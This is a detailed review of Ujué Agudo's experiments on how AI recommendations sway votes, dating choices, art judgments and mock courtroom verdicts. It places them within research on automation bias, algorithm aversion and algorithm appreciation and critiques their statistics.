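# Ujué Agudo's experiments and the research on automation bias, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

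## What are automation bias, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation, and where does Agudo's work come in?

Automation bias, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are three findings about how people use advice from machines. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's output instead of checking other information, so that the person makes errors when the aid does. Algorithm aversion means preferring human judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm performs better, especially after seeing it make a mistake. Algorithm appreciation means giving more weight to the same advice when it is labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than a person. In this research, "algorithm" can mean anything from a regression formula to a present-day AI system.

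Experiments on automation bias, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are hard to compare because the researchers put people in different situations and measured different things. This makes it hard to treat aversion and appreciation as opposites, or automation bias as excessive appreciation, even though the terms sound that way.

Ujué Agudo Díaz is a Spanish psychologist who studies how advice from an AI, or from something presented as an AI, changes people's decisions. She works at Bikolabs, the laboratory of the company Biko in Pamplona, and received her doctorate from the Universidad de Deusto in Bilbao in September 2021, supervised by Helena Matute. Her experiments appeared in three journal articles. *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions* (Agudo and Matute, 2021) covers choices about whom to vote for and whom to date. *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity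 of AI Artwork* was published in 2022. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, published in 2024, covers verdicts about defendants.

### Errors made with a faulty aid

Research on automation bias began with aircraft cockpits. Engineers had added automated aids to reduce human error, and psychologists suspected that the aids were also causing new kinds of error. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (1999). Their participants were 80 student volunteers, but Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) presented the result to the industry as a warning about modern cockpit design.

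Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the project. Each student completed eight simulated flights, each lasting a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever one of four gauges entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 such events across the eight flights. Half the students had an automated monitor that announced events and indicated which response to make. The experimenters warned this group that the monitor could fail but said the gauges and the map were always right.

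The monitor gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Failing to act because an aid gave no alert is an omission error. Students with the monitor missed 2.44 of the six events on average (a success rate of about 59%), while students without it missed 0.18 (about 97%). For six other events, the monitor gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Doing something wrong because an aid instructed it is a commission error. Students followed 3.92 of these six instructions on average. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

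Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for students without it. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the twelve it got wrong. Automation bias can therefore occur even when an aid improves overall accuracy, and a study that reports only total accuracy can miss it.

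The students underestimated the monitor's reliability, putting it at about 81 or 82% when it was actually 94%, so a high opinion of it was not why they followed it. Both kinds of error correlated with the belief that the monitor made their responses more accurate, and with the feeling that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map (correlations between 0.44 and 0.66).

In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that automation bias and complacency, which researchers had treated as separate problems, both come largely from how people direct their attention. Complacency is the poor monitoring of an automated system that leads operators to overlook its failures. When several tasks compete, people move attention away from the one that a machine seems to be handling, and then they either do not look at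 the raw information or look at it without taking it in. Beginners and experts both do this, and practice alone does not overcome it.

Skitka's results fit this account in part. In a second experiment, with 144 students, neither a co-pilot, nor the word "Verify" on the screen, nor an instruction that students *must* check the monitor's directives reduced omission or commission errors. Students who were taught beforehand about both kinds of error and how to avoid them made 2.59 commission errors out of six, against 3.84 after the ordinary training, but about as many omission errors. In the first experiment, if the monitor freed attention, one would expect the students who had it to track better with the joystick, but the two groups' tracking scores did not differ significantly.

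The flight experiments recorded which buttons people pressed but not where they looked, so it is unclear whether a student who obeyed a wrong instruction had failed to check the gauge or had read it and overruled it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a 2026 ethics article, calls the first case weak automation bias, in which people follow the system without consulting easily available contrary evidence, and the second strong automation bias, in which they know of that evidence and follow the system anyway. An account based on attention explains the weak form more easily.

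### Leaving a model after seeing it err

The idea of algorithm aversion comes from a different field, the study of forecasting. Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas have usually been more accurate. A meta-analysis of 136 studies found them about 10% more accurate on average. Yet people who could use such formulas often chose not to. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey investigated why.

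In their first study, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer at a business school. They saw eight facts about each real former applicant, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and had to predict how that person had later ranked among classmates. A statistical model built on the same kind of data also made predictions. Before the main task, one group saw the model's predictions for 15 applicants and the true results, another made 15 predictions of their own and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. The study focused on whether participants then chose their own forecasts or the model's to determine their bonus for ten further applicants. The bonus was a dollar for every forecast within five percentiles of the applicant's actual rank.

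The model's forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by nearly 27, so participants would have earned $1.78 by relying on the model, compared with $1.38 by relying on themselves. Yet people who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who had not, even if they had just seen it outperform them. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model was a little over 3 among those who had not seen its results and about 2.5 among those who had. Seeing their own larger errors hardly changed participants' confidence in their own forecasts.

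Dietvorst and colleagues found the same result on another task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers, where the model's average error was about half that of the participants. They also found it when the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgment cannot fully explain it. The hope that humans will occasionally be perfect cannot fully explain it either, because participants in every group thought the model was more likely than a person to get an answer exactly right.

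The experiments show how people react to seeing a model make mistakes, not a general dislike of models, though later writers have often cited them as evidence of one. In the groups that had no experience of either forecaster, people picked the model more often than the human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) drew attention to those groups in *Algorithm appreciation*, and their own experiments study people who have advice but no record of how good it has been.

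### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues used a procedure in which a person makes an estimate, receives advice and then estimates again. The measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 60, hears advice of 80 and settles on 70, the weight is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.5. Staying at 60 would score 0, and moving to 80 would score 1. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. Logg and colleagues changed scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1.

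In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. All of them then got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off his true weight. This number was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study, so the researchers could truthfully describe it either as the output of an algorithm that had run calculations on earlier participants' estimates or as those participants' average. The mean weight of advice was 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human label. At those averages, a person who first guessed 143 pounds would end at 152 under the algorithm label and 149 under the human label. Responses varied widely within each group (standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.35), so the average of 0.45 does not mean that a typical participant moved nearly halfway toward the advice.

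The gap also appeared on less factual questions. It was 0.37 against 0.21 for next week's chart positions of pop songs, and 0.38 against 0.26 for how much a stranger would enjoy a date with the person in a photograph. When Logg and colleagues described the dating task to 119 researchers and asked them to predict the outcome, on average they wrongly predicted that people would favour the human advice.

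Appreciation had limits too. It was weaker when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, as most of Dietvorst's participants did, than when they chose between the algorithm's and another adviser's. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

### Three measures that can disagree

Automation-bias experiments count the mistakes people make when an aid is sometimes wrong and they have other information that would expose its error. To study algorithm aversion, Dietvorst and colleagues had participants choose once between a human forecaster and an algorithm, and that choice was binding for the forecasts that followed. Weight of advice measures how far people move their estimates toward the advice they receive. It is evidence of algorithm appreciation when people move further toward advice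 labelled as coming from an algorithm than toward identical advice labelled as coming from a person.

Because these are different quantities, one person can show more than one of the effects. A forecaster might give an unfamiliar algorithm's advice more weight than a colleague's, stop using the algorithm after seeing it make errors for a week, and meanwhile miss a fault that a warning system failed to flag. Published data already show such combinations. Skitka's students underrated their monitor but still followed its false instructions, and the business-school model was popular until people saw its results.

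The experiments also differ in whether participants should have followed the machine. In Logg's weight-guessing task the advice was nearly perfect, and Dietvorst's model was better than the participants, so in both cases relying on the machine more would have made people more accurate. Only the automation-bias experiments gave people advice they should have rejected. A high weight of advice is therefore not evidence that someone would follow a machine's wrong advice.

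### How Agudo's thesis sorts the field

*La influencia de los algoritmos en las decisiones y juicios humanos*, Agudo Díaz's doctoral thesis (2021), describes appreciation and aversion as two lines of research with contradictory views of algorithmic advice. The emphasis was different in the article published five months earlier, where Agudo and Matute summed up the same literature as reporting, with some exceptions, "a certain aversion" to such advice.

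Agudo suggests that algorithm appreciation, a fairly recent finding, may be related to automation bias, the older and better documented tendency of professionals to accept what a computerised aid recommends. She cites an experiment on flight planning in which 40% of commercial pilots relied too much on the system and accepted plans considerably worse than the best available. She did not test the link, but it is plausible, given that the students who made the most errors in Skitka's study were those who believed that the monitor made them accurate. A direct test would have to give people *wrong* advice, labelled as either an algorithm's or a person's, and see whether more of them followed it when it was labelled as an algorithm's.

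Agudo Díaz objects to the wording of the aversion studies, few of which told participants that the advice came from an algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues called theirs a "model", and other researchers wrote of a "formula", a "statistical equation" or a "computer". She argues that these words don't bring to mind what people now picture as an algorithm, and that results from two or three decades ago may not hold because the technology has changed so much. Her point about age is fair, but the wording probably explains less than she implies, because people who had not seen Dietvorst's "model" fail were quite willing to bet on it.

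She also finds that the studies' methods differ too much to support a general conclusion. Some researchers observed whether people asked for the advice, others had them report how willing they were to accept it, and others measured how much it changed their answers. Only some paid participants for accuracy. She mistakenly credits the 2015 paper with showing that people accept a model's forecasts once they can adjust them, but none of its studies let participants do so. That finding comes from a 2018 paper by the same three researchers, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*.

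Agudo concludes that the dispute between appreciation and aversion can wait until we know whether algorithms influence people's decisions at all, which she considers the more basic question. The two questions can have different answers. A recommendation could sway someone who has no particular regard for algorithms, or who never notices the recommendation. It could also fail to influence someone who feels no aversion to algorithms.

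Earlier research had already shown that algorithms can influence people's decisions. Any weight of advice above zero is influence, and Agudo Díaz's thesis describes an experiment by Banker and Khetani (2019) in which 9% of shoppers chose a clearly inferior phone battery without a recommendation and 49% chose it when an algorithm recommended it. Agudo Díaz found that evidence was missing on more important decisions, so she studied choices of political candidates and romantic partners. She compared people's ratings of candidates that a fictitious algorithm had promoted, openly or covertly, with their ratings of candidates it had not promoted.

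## Do people follow or resist the algorithm in Agudo's voting, dating and art experiments?

The algorithm in Agudo and Matute's four experiments did not exist, so they first had to make people believe in it. Participants took a sham personality test online. Agudo took some of its questions from a test of political views and others from a defunct website that claimed to infer people's tastes from details such as their favourite kind of fries and whether they liked bumper cars. Everyone then received the same "personal" report. People tend to accept a vague description as an accurate portrait of themselves, as the psychologist Bertram Forer showed in 1949. In the first experiment, participants rated the report's accuracy at an average of 6.71 on a scale from 1 to 9.

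Participants next looked at 32 photographs of supposed politicians for one second each, believing that this would help the algorithm learn their preferences. They then saw eight new candidates from another country for two seconds each and rated their willingness to vote for each one from 1 to 9. In the group that received an explicit recommendation, four of the eight carried a badge reading "+90% compatibility". A comparison group saw the same faces with no badges. Agudo and Matute varied which four faces carried the badge from one participant to another.

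The covert recommendation relied on familiarity instead of a badge. The researchers included four of the final eight faces in the earlier series of photographs, several times each, so that they would feel familiar when participants rated them. People tend to like things more simply because they have seen them before, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. In the dating version, participants saw men or women, according to their stated preference, and rated how willing they were to message each one.

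### Badges for votes, familiar faces for dates

In the first experiment, which recruited 441 participants through Twitter, people who saw badges were more willing to vote for the candidates who had them. The effect size (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations) was 0.56. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. People who saw no badges rated both sets of faces alike.

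Familiarity had a much smaller effect. In the second experiment, 218 people saw four of the faces four times each beforehand and rated them 4.45 on average, compared with 4.34 for the new faces (d = 0.11). The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if repetition had no effect, was .058, just above the usual cut-off of .05. The test was one-sided, which means it counted only differences in the predicted direction, and a two-sided test would give about .12.

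For the third experiment, Agudo and Matute switched to dating and showed the repeated faces five times each. The participants were 280 users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. This time the repeated faces got significantly higher ratings (p = .003), but the faces with badges did not (p = .083). Several other things had also changed, including the language, the source of participants and the time limit, so Agudo and Matute ran a fourth experiment, with 400 people, that tested both kinds of recommendation on both kinds of choice. The badge significantly raised willingness to vote, and repetition significantly raised willingness to send a message. The other two combinations had no significant effect.

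They concluded that political choices are more sensitive to explicit recommendations and dating choices to covert ones. They speculated that people see voting as more objective than dating and so are readier to accept an algorithm's advice on it.

The effect sizes are below, along with those of a dating replication that Agudo reported only in her thesis.

| Experiment | People | Choice | Explicit (badge), d | Covert (repeated faces), d |
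|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 441 | Voting | 0.56 | not tested |
| Second | 218 | Voting | not tested | 0.11 |
| Third | 280 | Dating | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Replication (thesis only) | 180 | Dating | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Fourth | 400 in all | Voting | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Fourth | | Dating | 0.21 | 0.41 |

### A difference of degree

In the third experiment, the badge and the repeated faces had effects of the same size. Only one effect was statistically significant, but that does not show that it was stronger than the other. An interaction test, which compares the two effects directly, found no significant difference between them (p = .087).

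The fourth experiment provides better evidence, because the gap between explicit and covert recommendations did depend on whether people were choosing a politician or a date (p = .018). But neither advantage is statistically significant on its own. The published t-values imply p-values of roughly .06 for the badge's advantage in voting and .13 for the repeated faces' advantage in dating.

The two combinations counted as failures in the fourth experiment probably had some effect too. The published p-value for the badge in dating is .097, but a t-value of 2.80 would normally give a p-value of about .005. The published figure matches a correction for all 28 possible comparisons among the eight averages, although only four of them mattered. Agudo Díaz reports in a footnote that Wilcoxon tests, which use the ranks of the differences and do not assume a bell-shaped distribution, found significant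 effects in all four combinations. The largest p-value was .006, which is still significant after correcting for four comparisons. In the main text she still counts two of the four as failures, though she warns that the conclusion about context needs qualifying.

In the replication, the repeated faces had an effect and the badge had practically none, which would be the clearest support for the reversal if the result were reliable. Agudo Díaz doubted it because she had switched to more modern photographs and 44% of the badge group said they had not noticed the badge, compared with 22% in earlier experiments. She then changed the badge's colour for the 400-person experiment, where the share who missed it fell to about 21% and its effect on dating choices was 0.21.

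The contrast probably has some basis, because the badge had its two largest effects on votes and the repeated faces had their two largest on dates. But the contrast is between stronger and weaker influence, and the data do not show that people resist an algorithm's open advice about whom to date.

### What the badge needed, and what it measured

Agudo Díaz had assumed that people followed the badge because the sham test and report had won their trust. She checked this in another voting experiment with 300 people. Half took the test and read the report. The other half gave little more than their age, gender and political orientation, so the system had hardly any basis for a compatibility score.

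The badge raised candidates' scores whether or not people had read the report. Among those who had read it, candidates with the badge averaged 5.63 and those without it 5.23 (d = 0.31). Among those who had not, the averages were 5.45 and 5.16 (d = 0.22). The badge's effect did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = .48). This went against her hypothesis, but it fits Logg and colleagues' argument that people will take an algorithm's advice while knowing very little about it. Both effects were about as small as the badge's effects on dating choices, which is another reason not to make too much of the contrast between politics and dating.

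People who read the report trusted political algorithms more at the end of the experiment than at the start. They also rated the algorithm higher than other participants did on meeting their expectations (6.13 against 5.16). Yet they did not follow the badge significantly more, so asking them about trust would have revealed little about how far the badge could sway them.

These results don't demonstrate algorithm appreciation, because no participants received the same recommendation from a person. A recommendation attributed to a human matchmaker might have worked equally well or better, and Agudo Díaz acknowledges that other sources of influence might achieve as much. She deliberately left out a human adviser because services such as Tinder and Netflix do not compare their algorithms with one. That is a reasonable way to study whether recommendations influence people, but it cannot show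 how much of the influence came from the word "algorithm". The covert condition reveals even less about algorithms, because repeated faces become familiar no matter who or what selects them.

The experiments also don't show over-reliance. The candidates were fictitious and no rating was correct, so following the badge could not be a mistake in the way that following Skitka's faulty monitor was. Participants also had only a face to judge by, and in most of the experiments they saw it for only two seconds. Agudo and Matute left out party labels because party is probably the strongest influence on votes and would have obscured the effect of the recommendation. They did not expect their algorithm to win committed left-wing voters over to the right. Their findings apply to people with no strong initial preference.

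### Does it matter that dating is subjective?

The idea that people accept algorithms for objective tasks and reject them for subjective ones comes largely from *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019). They had participants rate the objectivity of tasks from 0 to 100. As Agudo Díaz summarises it, recommending a romantic partner scored 26, composing songs 30, predicting an election 57 and diagnosing a disease 77. Other participants rated how far they would trust a person or an algorithm with each task. On average they trusted people more, but their trust in algorithms was higher for the more objective tasks. For recommending a partner, trust was rated 59 for people and 37 for algorithms.

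These ratings do not clearly apply to Agudo's experiments. Predicting who will win an election is a different task from choosing whom to support, which may depend on personal values as much as choosing a date does. Agudo and Matute did not ask participants how objective they considered either choice, so their explanation remains a guess.

Castelo and colleagues also found that they could change how people saw a task. They described estimating a share price as a matter of either data or intuition. People trusted algorithms with only the data version when the algorithms were presented as having little in common with humans, but with both versions when they were presented as having human-like abilities.

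Agudo Díaz adapted this for dating, with 240 participants and the usual badge. One group read that algorithms are good at objective tasks such as giving directions, and that recommending a partner depends on data and rules. The other read that algorithms can now do intuitive things such as writing poetry, and that recommending a partner depends on intuition. In the data group, candidates with the badge averaged 5.15 and the others 4.85 (d = 0.20). In the intuition group, the averages were 5.19 and 5.16 (d = 0.02). She had expected the badge to raise averages in the intuition group instead, because those participants had just read that algorithms had the right skills.

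She took this to mean that presenting dating as an objective task makes people more open to an algorithm's advice. The evidence for that is weak, because the interaction was not significant (p = .095). The two groups also read different descriptions of both the task and the algorithm, so either could explain any real difference. The t-value for the badge in the data group was 2.68, the same as in the first dating experiment, where Agudo and Matute had counted the badge as a failure. The p-value fell from .083 to .039 because fewer averages were compared, which required a smaller correction. If the instructions had any effect, those about intuition may have weakened an existing effect of the badge. A third group with neutral instructions would have helped to settle this.

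*Making Sense of Recommendations* (Yeomans and colleagues, 2019) compared a computer system with strangers, friends and family at predicting which jokes a person would find funny. The system predicted better, but people were still reluctant to rely on it, partly because they thought a human's way of recommending was easier to understand. The study shows aversion in the full sense because it included a human alternative and measured who was right, while Agudo's dating experiments did neither. The result also suggests that people may reject advice on matters of taste because they don't understand how it was produced, rather than because the task is subjective.

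Recent meta-analyses give the subjectivity explanation little support. In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), which covers more than 160 studies and 80,000 participants by MIT Sloan's count, Qin and colleagues tried to reconcile the findings on aversion and appreciation. They argue that people prefer AI to humans only when they see it as more capable and see no need to tailor the decision to an individual. They split the studies at the median on perceived capability and perceived need for tailoring. Studies where AI rated high on capability and the need for tailoring rated low showed a small preference for AI (d = 0.20). The other three groups of studies showed a preference for humans, with effects between −0.36 and −0.70.

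*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* also tested something close to Castelo's distinction. Thirteen coders rated 93 decision contexts for how much logical reasoning and how much emotion each involved. According to the paper's supplement, neither rating helped predict when people would prefer AI, even when combined with the other or with the original ratings. For a given level of perceived AI capability, the average effect differed little between emotional and unemotional contexts: 0.18 and 0.07 where AI seemed capable, and −0.50 and −0.53 where it seemed less capable.

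Subjectivity could still matter. The coders did not rate it directly, and people may think AI less capable at a task because they consider the task subjective. Subjectivity would then act through perceived capability, which is close to what Castelo and colleagues found when they described algorithms as more human-like. A dating recommendation also needs to suit the individual, so Qin's framework would predict aversion to it no matter how capable people thought the algorithm was. But these studies compare AI with humans, and Agudo's experiment did not set the badge against a human recommendation.

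Two other meta-analyses from 2025 address this point less directly. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 effect sizes and found a small reluctance to accept AI that has been shrinking over time. It examined whether a task involves moral questions, private information or consequences for society, but not whether it is subjective. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a similarly small average aversion among consumers (d = −0.21), which varied with the domain and with the name researchers gave the AI. The variation by name gives some support to Agudo's complaint about the wording of older aversion studies.

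### The same music under two names

Agudo's art experiments are more about what people believe AI can do than about whether they follow it. In *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork*, Agudo, Arrese and colleagues (2022) showed 249 people in Spain a video of a piano improvisation and a painting that took shape in time with it. An AI had produced both. The researchers told 115 participants this and told the other 134 that two named human artists had made the work. Participants then rated from 0 to 10 how much the work had moved them and how much sensitivity the artist had.

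Participants who believed the artists were human rated them 5.84 for sensitivity, while those who knew about the AI rated it 4.03 (d = 0.68). The gap in emotion ratings was smaller (4.09 against 3.17, d = 0.35). A second experiment, with a purely musical piece and 250 people from Prolific, found a difference in sensitivity ratings similar in size to the first, with 6.90 for "an artist" and 5.53 for an AI (d = 0.66).

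The second experiment replicated the emotion result less clearly. Participants' answers to the single question about how much the piece had moved them showed no significant difference (5.58 against 5.18, p = .083). Their scores on an eight-item scale of aesthetic emotions did differ significantly (p = .043), but the t-values indicate that both tests were one-sided, and a two-sided test would have put this second p-value above .05 as well. People may feel slightly less when they know that a machine made the music, but these data cannot establish it.

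Agudo and colleagues describe the lower ratings as a cognitive bias against AI art. That is debatable for the sensitivity ratings, because someone who thinks a program has no feelings may be answering the question about the artist without hearing the music any differently. The quality ratings are better evidence of bias, though the researchers collected them only in the second experiment. Everyone heard the same piece, but it scored 7.33 when labelled as human work and 6.33 when labelled as AI work (d = 0.55).

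At the end of the second experiment, the researchers reversed what they had told participants about the composer and asked for new ratings. People who had been told the composer was human now heard that it was an AI, and their average rating for sensitivity dropped from 6.90 to 5.62. Ratings barely changed among those who were first told it was an AI and then that it was human. Ratings of emotion did not change significantly in either group. In their discussion, Agudo and colleagues write that participants changed their minds on "discovering" a human composer, but their figures show the change in the group that learned the composer was an AI. It is unclear why only that group's sensitivity ratings shifted. Perhaps some people did not believe the second story, since the researchers had just admitted that the first was false.

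These results resemble algorithm aversion in that people rated work attributed to a human above work attributed to a machine. But participants were judging a finished piece and its maker, not taking advice or making a decision. Someone who thinks little of an AI composer might still let an AI choose what to listen to next. Agudo Díaz makes a similar point about films. In Castelo's study, people said they trusted a human's film recommendations more than an algorithm's (76 points to 59), yet 40% of Spanish households in 2019 had a video service such as Netflix, which uses algorithms to recommend what to watch.

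## Do Agudo's courtroom experiments show automation bias?

Unlike Agudo's voting and dating experiments, her next experiments used tasks with right answers. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues gave people evidence about a defendant that pointed clearly one way, and an AI assessment that sometimes contradicted it.

In a human-in-the-loop process, an automated system gives an assessment and a person confirms or changes it. Lawmakers count on that person to catch the system's mistakes. Agudo and colleagues wanted to know whether people catch them, and whether they would do better if they had to commit to their own judgment before seeing the AI's.

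### RisCanvi and its two figures

The researchers modelled their procedure on RisCanvi, which the Catalan justice department introduced in 2009 to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend. According to El Periódico (2021), staff interview each prisoner every six months, and the algorithm uses the answers to rate the risk as high, medium or low. Officials can confirm or change the rating, and they consult it when they decide on parole, prison leave and transfers.

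Agudo and colleagues report that officials reportedly disagreed with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, and that only 18% of the prisoners it rated high-risk went on to reoffend. Together, these figures don't show that officials mostly confirmed wrong ratings, because the first covers all ratings and the second covers only the high ones. Suppose a system rates 300 prisoners high-risk, of whom 54 (18%) reoffend, and 700 low-risk, of whom 50 reoffend. An official who confirmed every rating would be right in 704 of the 1,000 cases, or about 70% of the time. Prisoners in the high-risk group would also be about two and a half times as likely to reoffend as the rest, so the high-risk rating would still carry some information.

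Officials may also agree with RisCanvi without deferring to it. Staff enter and validate the data themselves, so their own view of a prisoner is partly built into the rating. An official also needs a second person's approval to change a rating. Martínez Cristóbal, who studied RisCanvi and a Spanish system for predicting violence against women, attributes officials' deference partly to automation bias and partly to pressure within the administration to be cautious. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* treats such pressure as a separate problem. It cites a survey in which Canadian judges and lawyers preferred to use risk-assessment tools because doing so lowered their own professional risk, though many of them did not find the tools especially reliable. The 3.2% figure therefore doesn't measure how often officials would miss an error, which is a reason to run an experiment.

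### One wrong assessment in three

The first experiment had 150 participants from Spain. Each judged three cases: a homicide, a threat and a trespass. The cases came from ForenPsy 1.0, a set of 45 witness testimonies that other people had rated for how strongly each suggested guilt or innocence. For each case, participants read seven testimonies that all suggested guilt or all suggested innocence, five clearly and two less clearly. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the testimonies in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. The researchers did not tell participants the AI's error rate, because officials who use such systems usually don't know it.

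RisCanvi predicts a prisoner's future behaviour. Agudo and colleagues instead asked participants to judge what a defendant had done, because they thought this would be easier for people with no legal training.

The 76 people in the AI-first group saw the AI's assessment and clicked a button to confirm or modify it. Anyone who modified it then picked a high, medium or low probability of guilt. On the next screen, which no longer showed the AI's assessment, everyone in the group gave their own verdict on the same three-point scale. The 74 people in the judgment-first group took these two steps in the opposite order. Everyone read the testimonies before either step, so the AI-first group already knew the evidence when they saw the AI's assessment.

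A verdict counted as accurate if the testimonies supported it. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of the judgment-first group gave an accurate verdict of their own, compared with 36.8% of the AI-first group. The AI's influence also helped people when it was right, with 63.2% of the AI-first group judging both cases accurately, compared with 35.1% of the judgment-first group.

These results also suggest that the cases were harder than the researchers intended. A third of the judgment-first group got the verdict wrong in the last case before the AI gave its assessment.

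### How people can reject the AI and still be wrong

Compliance, in these experiments, means ending the confirm-or-modify step with the same verdict as the mistaken AI. Only 25 of the 150 participants complied. It would be natural to conclude that the other 125 caught the error, but most of them did not. The AI had chosen one end of the scale and the testimonies pointed to the other, so everyone who was neither compliant nor accurate must have chosen "medium". Subtraction gives their number:

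| Confirm-or-modify step, AI wrong | Accurate | Compliant | "Medium" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first (76 people) | 26 (34.2%) | 15 (19.7%) | 35 (46.1%) |
| Judgment-first (74 people) | 32 (43.2%) | 10 (13.5%) | 32 (43.2%) |

Nearly half of the participants neither accepted the AI's verdict nor rejected it outright, so a study that counted only compliance would have found little influence.

The influence is clearest in the judgment-first group. Of its 74 people, 49 (66.2%) were accurate before they saw the wrong assessment, and only 32 (43.2%) were accurate afterwards, so at least 17 gave up an accurate verdict. Since only ten people in the group complied, at least seven of the 17 must have moved to "medium".

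By the researchers' scoring, that was a mistake, because the testimonies were clear. But the AI had already been right twice, and a participant who thought it had information the witnesses lacked could reasonably have become less sure. Its accuracy of two cases out of three was also about the same as that of unaided participants in the last case, so giving it some weight was not obviously foolish. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* considers a similar objection, that people who defer because they lack confidence in themselves are being rational. It replies that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's real abilities justify, however confident the person feels. By that standard, fully agreeing with the AI against seven witnesses is much easier to call a bias than answering "medium", which is hard to classify.

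### More cases and a finer scale

The second experiment had 260 Spanish-speaking participants, mostly from Mexico and Spain. It used nine cases, and the AI's assessment was wrong in three of them. The researchers wrote six new cases with ChatGPT, had 52 volunteers rate the testimonies, and dropped the ambiguous ones, leaving five clear testimonies per case. Participants now gave their own judgment on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant a high probability of guilt, but still used the three-point scale when they modified the AI's assessment.

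Seeing the AI's assessment first again shifted people's own judgments toward it. When the testimonies pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, the average rating was 18.1 in the judgment-first group and 28.2 in the AI-first group (d = 0.53). When the testimonies pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8 (d = 0.48). These differences of nine to ten points are medium-sized effects, but the AI-first averages stayed well on the correct side of 50.

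The order made little difference to compliance. In the AI-first group, 24.2% followed the AI in at least one of the three wrong cases, compared with 21.1% of the judgment-first group (p = .545). The researchers had preregistered the expectation that order would affect compliance. These percentages overstate compliance relative to the first experiment, because participants had three chances to comply instead of one. In the AI-first group, average compliance per case must have been between 8% and 24%.

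In the confirm-or-modify step, 29.5% of the AI-first group and 31.3% of the judgment-first group were accurate in all three cases where the AI was wrong. The same subtraction as before gives 61 people in each group who never complied but chose "medium" at least once.

Agudo and colleagues write that the wrong assessments again lowered the judgment-first group's performance to the level of the other group. The second experiment cannot establish this because it measured the group's performance differently before and after they saw the AI's assessments. The earlier results were average judgments on a 100-point scale, while the later ones were the share of people who were right in all three cases on a three-point scale. Being right in all three cases is also a demanding standard. If success in one case were independent of success in another, people who were accurate 68% of the time would get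 all three right only 31% of the time. Only the first experiment provides evidence that accuracy fell after people had already judged correctly.

Correct assessments seemed to improve participants' judgments less than wrong ones worsened them. They lowered the average rating from 18.9 to 16.9 for innocent defendants and raised it from 77.8 to 81.3 for guilty ones. Neither difference was significant, but the combined test was (p = .022), so a small benefit is likely. The researchers concluded that correct support "is not as beneficial as it may seem", but they had deliberately made the cases easy, which left little room for improvement. The benefit might have been larger in harder cases.

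### Is it anchoring?

The researchers propose anchoring as the explanation, the tendency to rely too much on the first piece of information one receives. If so, an official who sees a "high risk" rating first would make a judgment closer to that rating than one who reads the prisoner's file first. Judging first should help because people would start from their own verdict. It might also serve as a "cognitive forcing function", other researchers' term for a step that makes people think a problem through before they can take a shortcut.

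Anchoring could explain the difference between the two groups' own judgments. It explains less well why people in the first experiment then abandoned accurate verdicts they had already reached. If people anchored on whatever came to mind first, they should have kept their own verdicts. Perhaps the confirm-or-modify screen gave them a new anchor by having them start from the AI's assessment. Someone correcting "high" may find it natural to move one step, to "medium". Or perhaps they treated the assessment as evidence and gave it some weight, as people do with advice. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing some participants a rating and telling them it was random. Anchoring would still pull them toward it, but they would have no reason to treat it as advice.

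Earlier experiments had given more support for having people judge before they see an algorithm's advice. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) had participants estimate, from 0 to 100, the chance that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Agudo and colleagues report that accuracy was highest among people who estimated both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had people pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish, sometimes with a wrong suggestion from an AI. Those who answered before seeing the suggestion did better and followed it less, though it still influenced them.

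Agudo's results conflict with these on the most practical point, the decision people make after seeing the AI's assessment. Judging first improved the accuracy of that decision by nine percentage points in the first experiment and by less than two in the second, and neither gain was significant. The first experiment was too small to settle the matter, because an effect would have had to be more than twice as large as the one observed for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The results are also hard to compare directly with Green and Chen's, because Green and Chen's accuracy figures covered good and bad assessments together, while Agudo and colleagues looked separately at cases where the AI was wrong.

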